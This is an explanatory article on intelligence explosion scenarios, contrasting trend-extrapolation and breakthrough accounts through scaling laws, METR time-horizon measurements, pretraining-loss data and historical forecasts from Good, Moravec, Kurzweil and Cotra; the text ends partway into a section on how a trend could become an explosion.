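# Intelligence explosion scenarios: extending current trends or awaiting a fundamental theory of intelligence

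## What an intelligence explosion is and two accounts of how it could start

An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration in which AI improves AI research, which yields more capable AI. Each generation of systems helps produce the next sooner than people could alone, until some limit, such as a shortage of chips or workable ideas, slows the process. The term usually refers to the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most cognitive work, to systems far beyond human ability.

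Nobody has yet observed an intelligence explosion, and people who think one is possible disagree about what would start it. Some expect it to result from AI companies continuing to buy more computing power, refine their algorithms and train larger systems. Others think it can't begin without a new discovery, perhaps a general explanation of what intelligence is or a new way for machines to learn, even if companies keep buying more chips.

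### Good's argument

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the idea its name. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued from a definition, in four steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is one kind of intellectual work.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
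4. Those machines would be better designers still, so the step repeats, and human intelligence falls far behind.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. By assumption, people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a far better designer should be able to improve on their work. That holds only if better designs exist, and the process speeds up only if the designers' ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding those designs. Good measured neither condition. He concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was docile enough to explain how they could control it. Some later quotations drop this proviso, but the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge kept it when he reproduced the passage in *Technological Singularity*, the essay that brought Good's idea to a wider public.

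The argument begins with a machine that already exists, and none of its four steps depends on how people came to build it. Good's views on how to build it changed in emphasis. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that better programming might be enough, but thought it might also be necessary to build machines with partly random networks resembling the brain, and to train them like babies, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement. He suggested that the main problem was to reach the latent intelligence of a small lizard. In this picture, researchers need an insight to reach the lizard's level, and after that they need only more money. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more than the lizard, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that.

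By 1965, Good thought understanding had to come first, because the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would have to learn more about the brain, about how people think, or about both. He offered his own theory for this, while expecting that the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. His predicted dates were wrong. In the 1962 essay he guessed 1978, and in the later paper he thought the machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. Neither error affects the four steps, because they don't include a date.

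Current versions of the argument assume less than Good did. To improve AI, a system has to be good at AI research, but it does not have to surpass people at everything. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, says that weak forms of the loop arguably exist already, because AI helps to write research code, design chips and search for better network designs. For an explosion, AI would have to contribute enough that each round of improvement speeds up the next, even as the research gets harder.

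### How current AI systems are built

The leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest networks have a trillion or more parameters. An automated training procedure sets them by starting from random values, comparing the network's output with the desired output on many examples, and adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce the error.

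A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Its training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each successive fragment of an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, each attempt is scored, and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely. Reinforcement learning used to be a small final step, but Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training have started to match and overtake pretraining in the computing power they use.

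Once training ends, the developers freeze the model's parameters. The model can still look things up, use software tools and use more computation to reason before it answers, but its parameters do not ordinarily change in response to what it encounters in use. Many disputes about what current AI lacks concern these fixed parameters.

Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of arithmetic available for training and running these systems. Scaling means increasing compute, model size and data together. Researchers have found that pretraining loss falls along a fairly smooth curve with scaling, and each doubling of an input brings roughly the same proportional improvement. These patterns are called scaling laws. They describe the loss, and it is less certain how a given fall in loss translates into useful abilities. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with less arithmetic, so forecasters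 often use the term "effective compute", which is compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. If a laboratory doubles its hardware and finds methods that need a third of the computation, its effective compute grows sixfold.

Pretraining a large neural network and then applying reinforcement learning is the present paradigm, meaning the basic recipe by which developers build AI systems.

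### The two scenarios

In a trend scenario, continuing present methods and rates of progress is enough to start an intelligence explosion. Research continues, with laboratories improving their algorithms every year at roughly the same rate as they have for a decade or more. At some point, the resulting systems do enough of the work of AI research for the loop to begin.

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the name "prosaic AGI" to the central possibility here, a system that can replicate human behaviour although its makers have discovered nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of AGI coming about this way above ten percent, but did not predict it. He argued that if AGI might come from known techniques, researchers could begin at once to study how to make such a system safe. He took the possibility seriously mainly because, over the previous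 thirty years, learning algorithms with large amounts of data and computation had done surprisingly well against approaches that required their designers to understand how to think. A trend scenario goes further. It adds that progress will continue at its present rate until known techniques produce AGI, and that the resulting system will then speed up AI research.

In a breakthrough scenario, an intelligence explosion cannot start until someone makes a discovery that AI research still lacks. The strict version requires a fundamental theory of intelligence, meaning a general explanation of what intelligence is and how to produce it that engineers could use to derive a design. A looser version requires only a new learning method, which might work even if no one could explain why.

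John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, gave the classic statement of the breakthrough view. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that most researchers in the field believe "new fundamental ideas are required", and that therefore nobody can predict when human-level intelligence will arrive. Forecasters can project the growth of a quantity that people already measure, but they have no such measurements for an idea that nobody has had yet. In slides for a talk, McCarthy put the date at "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years", and flatly rejected the suggestion that a thousandfold increase in computer speed, or bigger neural networks, would be enough.

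McCarthy thought the computers of the late 1970s were already fast enough, and that the obstacle was not knowing how to program them. He also thought an AI system might one day make itself more and more intelligent by thinking about AI, but that the field had not yet reached the level at which this could begin. He therefore accepted something close to Good's explosion, but thought a discovery was needed before it could start.

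### What counts as a breakthrough

Researchers publish thousands of papers with new ideas every year, and if each idea counted as a breakthrough, we could not tell the two scenarios apart. A workable test is to imagine that researchers never make a particular discovery while everything else continues to grow. The discovery was an incremental improvement if AI systems would still gain the same abilities, later and at greater cost, and a breakthrough if they would never gain them at any affordable scale.

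The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that groups of neurons that become active together are the units of thought, and Good modified this proposal into what he called a "subassembly" theory. An explanatory theory of this kind, if correct and complete enough, would specify what a machine has to contain. Engineers who need that specification cannot get it by making an existing machine larger, so the theory would count as a breakthrough.

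The board game Go provides a past case of a new learning method succeeding. In 2007 McCarthy called the poor play of Go programs a "scandalous weakness". He blamed it on programmers' failure to understand an intellectual mechanism behind human play. Human players seem to divide a position into parts, analyse each one and then work out how they interact. Ten years later Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. A neural network guided its search for good moves and was trained on the results of that search. Nobody had first worked out the mechanism that McCarthy thought was missing. Faster hardware would not have fixed the older programs either, because Go has too many possible continuations to search by brute force. The episode is evidence against the strict version of the breakthrough scenario, at least for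 board games, and in favour of the looser one.

The sparse mixture of experts is an incremental improvement in model design. It divides a network into many parts and activates only a few for any given piece of text, so a very large model costs much less to run. Without it, developers would have had to pay more for the same performance or wait for cheaper chips. Genewein and colleagues attribute the steady gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small, accumulated changes. A forecaster who extrapolates effective compute has already counted these changes.

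Some proposed discoveries are hard to classify. The most important is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills from experience after training ends. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the current recipe, unchanged, will not reach human-level AGI. Yet they class continual learning, along with much longer working memory, as an "evolution" of the current paradigm, because a very large research community is already working on it with the most advanced models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or training procedures. Their classification depends on how researchers are approaching the problem, and it could prove wrong if current approaches fail.

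It is also unclear which account fits the views of Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind. In October 2026, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), he expected AGI in two to three years, having spoken of five to ten years as recently as December 2025. In April 2026 he had named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. If ordinary research can solve them, he holds a trend view, but if one of them needs a new idea, he is forecasting a breakthrough within three years.

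### The date and the speed are separate questions

How an intelligence explosion would start is a separate question from when AGI will arrive and how fast events will move afterwards, though the three are easily confused. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level to far superhuman.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats timelines and takeoff as separate disagreements. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. Christiano has instead called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Under either definition, an early date is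 compatible with a gradual takeoff. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2028 but nothing far beyond it for another ten years, or human-level AI in 2080 and a transition lasting a week.

The starting mechanism and the date are less closely linked than they seem, since both accounts have had adherents who expected early dates and others who expected late ones. Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion partly into "scaling maximalists", who expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and "paradigm shift advocates", whose dates run from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. This reasonably describes where many experts now stand, but it can give the impression that believing in trends commits one to an early date.

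| | Early date | Late date |
|---|---|---|
| **Trend** | Dario Amodei: Nobel-level AI within one to two years of January 2026 | Hanson: at least a century from 2012, perhaps many centuries |
| **Breakthrough** | Yann LeCun in 2024: several years, if not a decade, and possibly much longer | Gary Marcus: a sceptic of deep learning, in a group whose dates begin in the 2050s |

Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a loop in which systems good at coding and research produce the next generation of models, and Sarma and colleagues use him as their example of a scaling maximalist. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then at Meta, argues that language models that produce text one fragment at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of the world and cannot plan. He has proposed a different architecture that would learn abstract representations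 by observation, and he warned that his 2024 estimate had a long tail. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that deep learning, the approach behind today's large neural networks, can reach human-level intelligence. The date in his cell is for the RAND study's category and is not his own forecast. McCarthy fits the lower row but neither column, because he held that no date could be given.

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, shows how an extrapolation can produce a very late date for human-level AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, written in 2012 after a conference in his old field, he estimated that the field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with similar experience roughly agreed. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.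 Hanson drew the more cautious conclusion that at least a century remained, and maybe a great many centuries.

Hanson kept putting the question to specialists until 2017, asking each about their own subfield as people saw it twenty years before. Melanie Mitchell gave 5 percent for reasoning by analogy and Murray Shanahan 10 percent for knowledge representation. The figure for robotic grasping was below 1 percent. Boi Faltings, however, said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human ability twenty years earlier. This is a trend view because it assumes that progress accumulates steadily. Hanson holds that most innovation consists of many small advances and an occasional larger one (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*).

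The estimate is weak because it rests on a few informal answers and assumes a constant rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates in this way by assuming that AI continues to progress at the average rate observed so far, and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. On those assumptions, Hanson's responses imply a wait of 372 years. A larger 2016 survey of researchers, in which more respondents reported acceleration, implies 36 years. The specialists' answers on language show how badly assuming a constant rate can mislead. In 2013, Claire Cardie judged that natural language processing had come 20 percent of the way to human level in twenty years, which would leave another eighty years at a constant rate. Ten years later, the language model GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on an exam covering 57 subjects. Sarma and colleagues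 note that human experts score around 90 percent on it.

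## What the trend scenarios extrapolate, and how such forecasts have fared

Three things have to be true for present trends to lead to an intelligence explosion. The inputs to AI, mainly computing power and better algorithms, must keep growing. More input must keep producing more capable systems. And the abilities researchers measure must be the ones AI research depends on, because a system could pass every programming test and still be bad at deciding what to investigate.

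### Whether the inputs will keep growing

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly rates. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the past decade, spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year.

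| Input | Growth in one year | Growth in five years at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5x | 8x |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5x | 98x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 243x |
| Effective compute (product) | 11.25x | about 180,000x |

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of these to measure. Researchers choose a result and measure how much computation it takes to reach it. A standard example is the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Each year, developers have needed about a third as much computation as the year before to match it. For recent models, one estimate of the gain is closer to sixfold a year, which would raise the product to 22.5.

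Spending is the least secure factor, because it can't grow at this rate for long. An industry that spends $100 billion this year would have to spend nearly $10 trillion five years from now, more than the annual output of any country except the United States and China. If spending levelled off while the other two rates held, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and the growth that now takes ten years would take about fifteen. It could take even longer, since researchers use a lot of computing power to test new algorithms, and a freeze in spending would probably slow their work too.

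Growing inputs also make existing abilities cheaper without adding new ones. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even a fourfold yearly fall in cost would bring a job that needs $1 billion of computing today to just under $1,000 in ten years. That would change the economy a great deal, but if a system can't do some part of AI research, a thousand cheap copies of it can't either. The trend scenario therefore depends on how ability grows with compute, which Genewein and colleagues leave open. New abilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, or each further step might require ten times as much as the last.

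### What more computing power buys

Scaling laws give the most precise answer available, although they describe prediction error and not ability. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

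L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of text fragments in the training data. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the errors from having too small a model and too little data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

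A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, has a predicted loss of 1.94. Making both numbers ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computation lowers it to 1.75, a fall about half as large as the first. Even if compute grows exponentially, the loss therefore falls more and more slowly towards 1.69.

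Ability need not level off as well. A small fall in average loss could bring a large gain in usefulness, because most text is easy to predict and much of the remaining avoidable error may lie where prediction takes knowledge or reasoning, such as in the next step of a proof. But we can't calculate the size of that gain from the formula, which is a curve fitted to past models, and no theory guarantees that the curve will continue. Genewein and colleagues note that simple scaling laws have been highly predictive over limited ranges but have broken down in some cases.

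### Measuring ability by the length of a task

Forecasters who want to extrapolate ability directly have mostly used the time horizon, a measure based on task length that was developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A score of 80 percent on an exam is hard to interpret, and an exam cannot track further progress once models score 100 percent, whereas task length has no upper limit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took from seconds to many hours, then gave AI systems the same tasks. METR ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

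METR then fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs. In simplified form it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person takes, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter. If β is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon.

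A horizon of two hours means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks of the tested kind that take a skilled person two hours. The AI itself may finish them in minutes.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, but the trend looked steeper. According to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, the update shows horizons doubling about every 3.5 months for models released from 2024 on.

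The two rates give dates about a year apart. METR's figure for March 2026 was 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks after about 24 months, in early 2028. At 3.5 months per doubling, it would reach them after about 12 months, in early 2027.

Errors in the starting figure matter less than the choice of rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts at which people had failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. An error of that size would move the date for month-long tasks by four to eight months.

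A more basic problem is that equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time a human needs. In the refitted data, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this range in 2023 and 2024, so the tasks may account for part of the apparent speed-up in those years. Outside this range, Fithian finds that difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, which makes extrapolation more defensible, at least within the range of task lengths tested.

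METR's tasks are no longer long enough to measure the time horizons of the most capable models precisely. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had just received an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, explained that month in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that METR had few very long tasks, and that for many of those it had guessed the human time instead of measuring it. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of the hardest tasks. Measuring a horizon of a month would mean paying experts to spend a month or more on each of many tasks, and developers would have released new models by then.

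METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still warns in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

### Whether measured ability has sped up

A trend scenario does not require acceleration, but anyone extrapolating has to decide which part of the past to extend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration in METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The ECI combines many benchmarks into a single scale by estimating how hard each one is.

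For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to only the earlier data, checked its predictions against the following months, then added another data point and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a dramatic curve just because it is flexible enough to fit past data.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures about as well, so it is unclear from the study whether the faster pace is steady or still increasing.

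WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not targeted with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answers. They also overlap in what they test, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

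If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, each developer may get that gain only once. A company that starts by using a small share of its computing power for reinforcement learning can raise that share very quickly, but only until it makes up most of the total. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a late 2026 entry in a running thread, finds that progress at individual companies fits this pattern. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed during 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but neither company has sped up twice. Some people attribute Anthropic's change to AI helping with its own development, but nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later. On that reading, progress could continue at the faster rate, but there is no reason to expect another doubling.

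### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss is the quantity that scaling laws describe, and OpenAI had not given outsiders such a long record of it before. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so progress in prediction is central to progress in AI.

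OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next. A loss of 0.904, about the figure for GPT-4o, corresponds to a typical probability of 40 percent.

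In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability given to the correct fragment therefore rose by a relative 2 percent a year before the break and 17 percent a year after it. If effective compute grows steadily, a scaling law predicts that the loss will fall more and more slowly, so something must have changed in the compute, the algorithms or the measurement.

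METR puts the multiple between four and ten, depending on how it fits the trend. OpenAI has acknowledged that the code sample is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into fragments, which came with GPT-4o in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. The change in how text is divided would distort comparisons with models before GPT-4o, but would not easily explain a break two years later.

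A more damaging objection is that the break may reflect improvements that had built up in the years before it. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could apply the accumulated improvements together, on hardware it had acquired in the meantime. gw calls this the null hypothesis, the ordinary explanation that any more exciting one must improve on.

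If gw is right, the best estimate of OpenAI's underlying pace is the average over the whole period. The two fitted lines imply an average fall of 0.04 to 0.05 a year from 2022 to late 2026, about twice the slope before the break and less than a third of the slope after it. OpenAI's loss should then fall more slowly again once the company has used up its backlog, whereas the steep fall should continue through 2027 if its research is itself moving faster.

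Anthropic's data give gw's explanation some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes the company's loss curve. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because the loss had not stalled beforehand. The companies use different text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Still, the sharpest break appears at the company that had the longest pause, which is what we would expect if the break is mostly catching up.

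Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't register the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces his comparison of OpenAI models, using a capability index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
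| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The reasoning models gained 15 to 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. Someone who extrapolated OpenAI's loss over this period would therefore have missed most of the large improvement that users saw.

In 2026, by contrast, the loss fell sharply, but METR saw no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. Techkoll describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers offered on 5 December. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts one fragment at a time. In a benchmark, a model can write thousands of fragments, trying an approach, checking it and starting again. Its score therefore depends both on how good each prediction is and on how well it uses a long series of them. The balance between the two has changed over time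 in OpenAI's models. If the company mainly improved the use of long outputs in 2024 and 2025, and mainly improved individual predictions in 2026, the combined result could look like one steady trend.

The researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If they are right, forecasters should not add the new acceleration in loss to the existing trend in ability, because the acceleration may be what has kept that trend going. Epoch AI's scores are consistent with this. The best ECI score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 155.1 in December and 158.6 in early March 2026, a pace of about 15 points a year both before and after December. Only the last month of scores comes after the break in the loss, so later scores are a better test.

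### Whether the tests measure what AI research needs

Most of these measures cover work that a computer can check, but much of AI research isn't that kind of work. METR looked at other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Horizons for mathematics and science questions were growing about as fast as for software, or faster. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling well under once a year. These data were less reliable than those from METR's own tests, but they suggest that AI as a whole doesn't have a single rate of improvement.

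METR's November 2026 update included tasks closer to research judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the best recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

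The writer Ramez Naam makes the most direct challenge. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their own companies. The extrapolation gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability. Naam puts this at 133 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 177 times the horizon at Google, implying horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes respectively.

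Some of this gap could come from how the figures were constructed. Naam derives his 26.7 hours from ECI scores rather than measuring it directly. Some of the tasks that employees set also turn out to be impossible or badly specified, and a few of these make 80 percent success hard to reach at any task length. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies whose data he uses. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tests, so at least part of the gap is real.

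If the ratio between benchmark horizons and horizons on real work stays at 133, the gap is about seven doublings. Horizons on real work would then run about two years behind the benchmark if they double every 3.5 months, or about four years behind if they double every seven months. A trend scenario can accommodate that lag by moving its dates later. Naam finds, however, that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon on real work rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If the gap keeps growing, benchmark trends can't be used to date the automation of research, even with a fixed delay added. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish this, and companies have only just begun to publish the figures, but this comparison matters most for the trend scenario.

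### Forecasts from the power of the brain

Long before AI had capabilities worth plotting, people were forecasting human-level AI, mostly by extrapolating trends in hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain and asked when machines would match it. In *Mind Children* (1988) he put the brain at about 10 trillion operations a second, and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. Ten years later, in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, he raised the estimate to 100 trillion by comparing the retina with computer vision programs that did similar work, then scaling up to the whole brain. He expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s.

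These forecasts predicted hardware well. By 2010 the fastest supercomputers exceeded Moravec's first estimate more than a hundredfold, and in the early 2020s a consumer graphics card could do about 100 trillion simple operations a second. But nobody had human-level AI in 2010. Moravec had assumed that suitable software would arrive at about the same time as the hardware, and his extrapolation did not support that assumption.

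The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast hardware and software separately. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain around 2020, at about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, and machines to pass as human in conversation by 2029. He allowed the extra years for software, which he thought researchers would obtain largely by scanning the brain and copying its methods. Computers at that price have fallen short of his forecast by a factor of ten or more. The 2029 date seems much more plausible now than it did in 2005, but developers made this progress by training neural networks on text, without the detailed knowledge of the brain that his schedule relied on.

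In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy made the most careful forecast of this type. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Unlike Moravec, who had looked at the computing power needed to run a mind, Cotra looked at the much larger amount needed to train one.

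She began with several guesses at how much computation training would take with the algorithms of 2020. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations, and the highest was all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41. She gave the most weight to estimates in between, for training a neural network of roughly the brain's capacity. She then projected how better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how fast hardware would get cheaper and how much a developer would be willing to spend. Her median estimate for when that spending would buy enough computation was about 2050.

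Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that a brain and an AI use computation so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. The computation required depends on the algorithm, and the one that eventually works may be one nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky cited Moravec's date of 2010 as an earlier failure of the same method. He also noted that Cotra's median was thirty years away, as AI forecasts are reputed to be. He thought AGI would probably come before 2050, and did not conclude from his objections that it was further away.

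Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was meant to bound the date, not pinpoint it. If researchers could build transformative AI by brute force with known methods once they had enough computation, a better method would only bring the date forward. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because a new algorithm is a reason to expect AI sooner than the calculation implies, but it doesn't answer supporters of the breakthrough scenario, who deny that known methods would work at any affordable scale. Cotra's forecast provides no evidence on that point, since it assumes that training with enough computation would succeed.

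Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. Her largest measurable error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, which would have made algorithms about five times as efficient between 2020 and 2026. If efficiency instead tripled every year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, it grew more than 700-fold over that period. Yudkowsky was right that the algorithm matters more than the comparison with the brain. But the improvement came from many small refinements to a known method, and forecasters can extrapolate that kind of progress if they measure the rate correctly.

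### Recent forecasts

Cotra also underestimated progress over a much shorter period, and with much better data. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below 40. The best model was then at about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 by year's end, but she allowed for a possible speed-up. By early March the longest horizon was already about 12 hours, reached by a model released only two and a half months after the previous leader, and Cotra wrote that her forecast looked much too conservative.

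Her error is a reason not to assume that a steep trend is about to level off. But this was a single forecast about software tasks, where a computer can usually check the result and AI has improved fastest.

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts runaway AI progress fairly soon. Its forecast was much too high when measured against work inside AI companies. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, the horizons it projected were 111 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google. Impossible and badly specified tasks may inflate these ratios too, but their effect would have to be very large to account for the error.

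## How a continued trend could turn into an explosion

In an intelligence explosion, the pace of AI progress itself rises, so steady exponential growth does not qualify, however fast it is. If effective compute grows tenfold this year and tenfold again next year, AI improves quickly but at a constant pace, and the growth depends on companies buying more chips and hiring more researchers.

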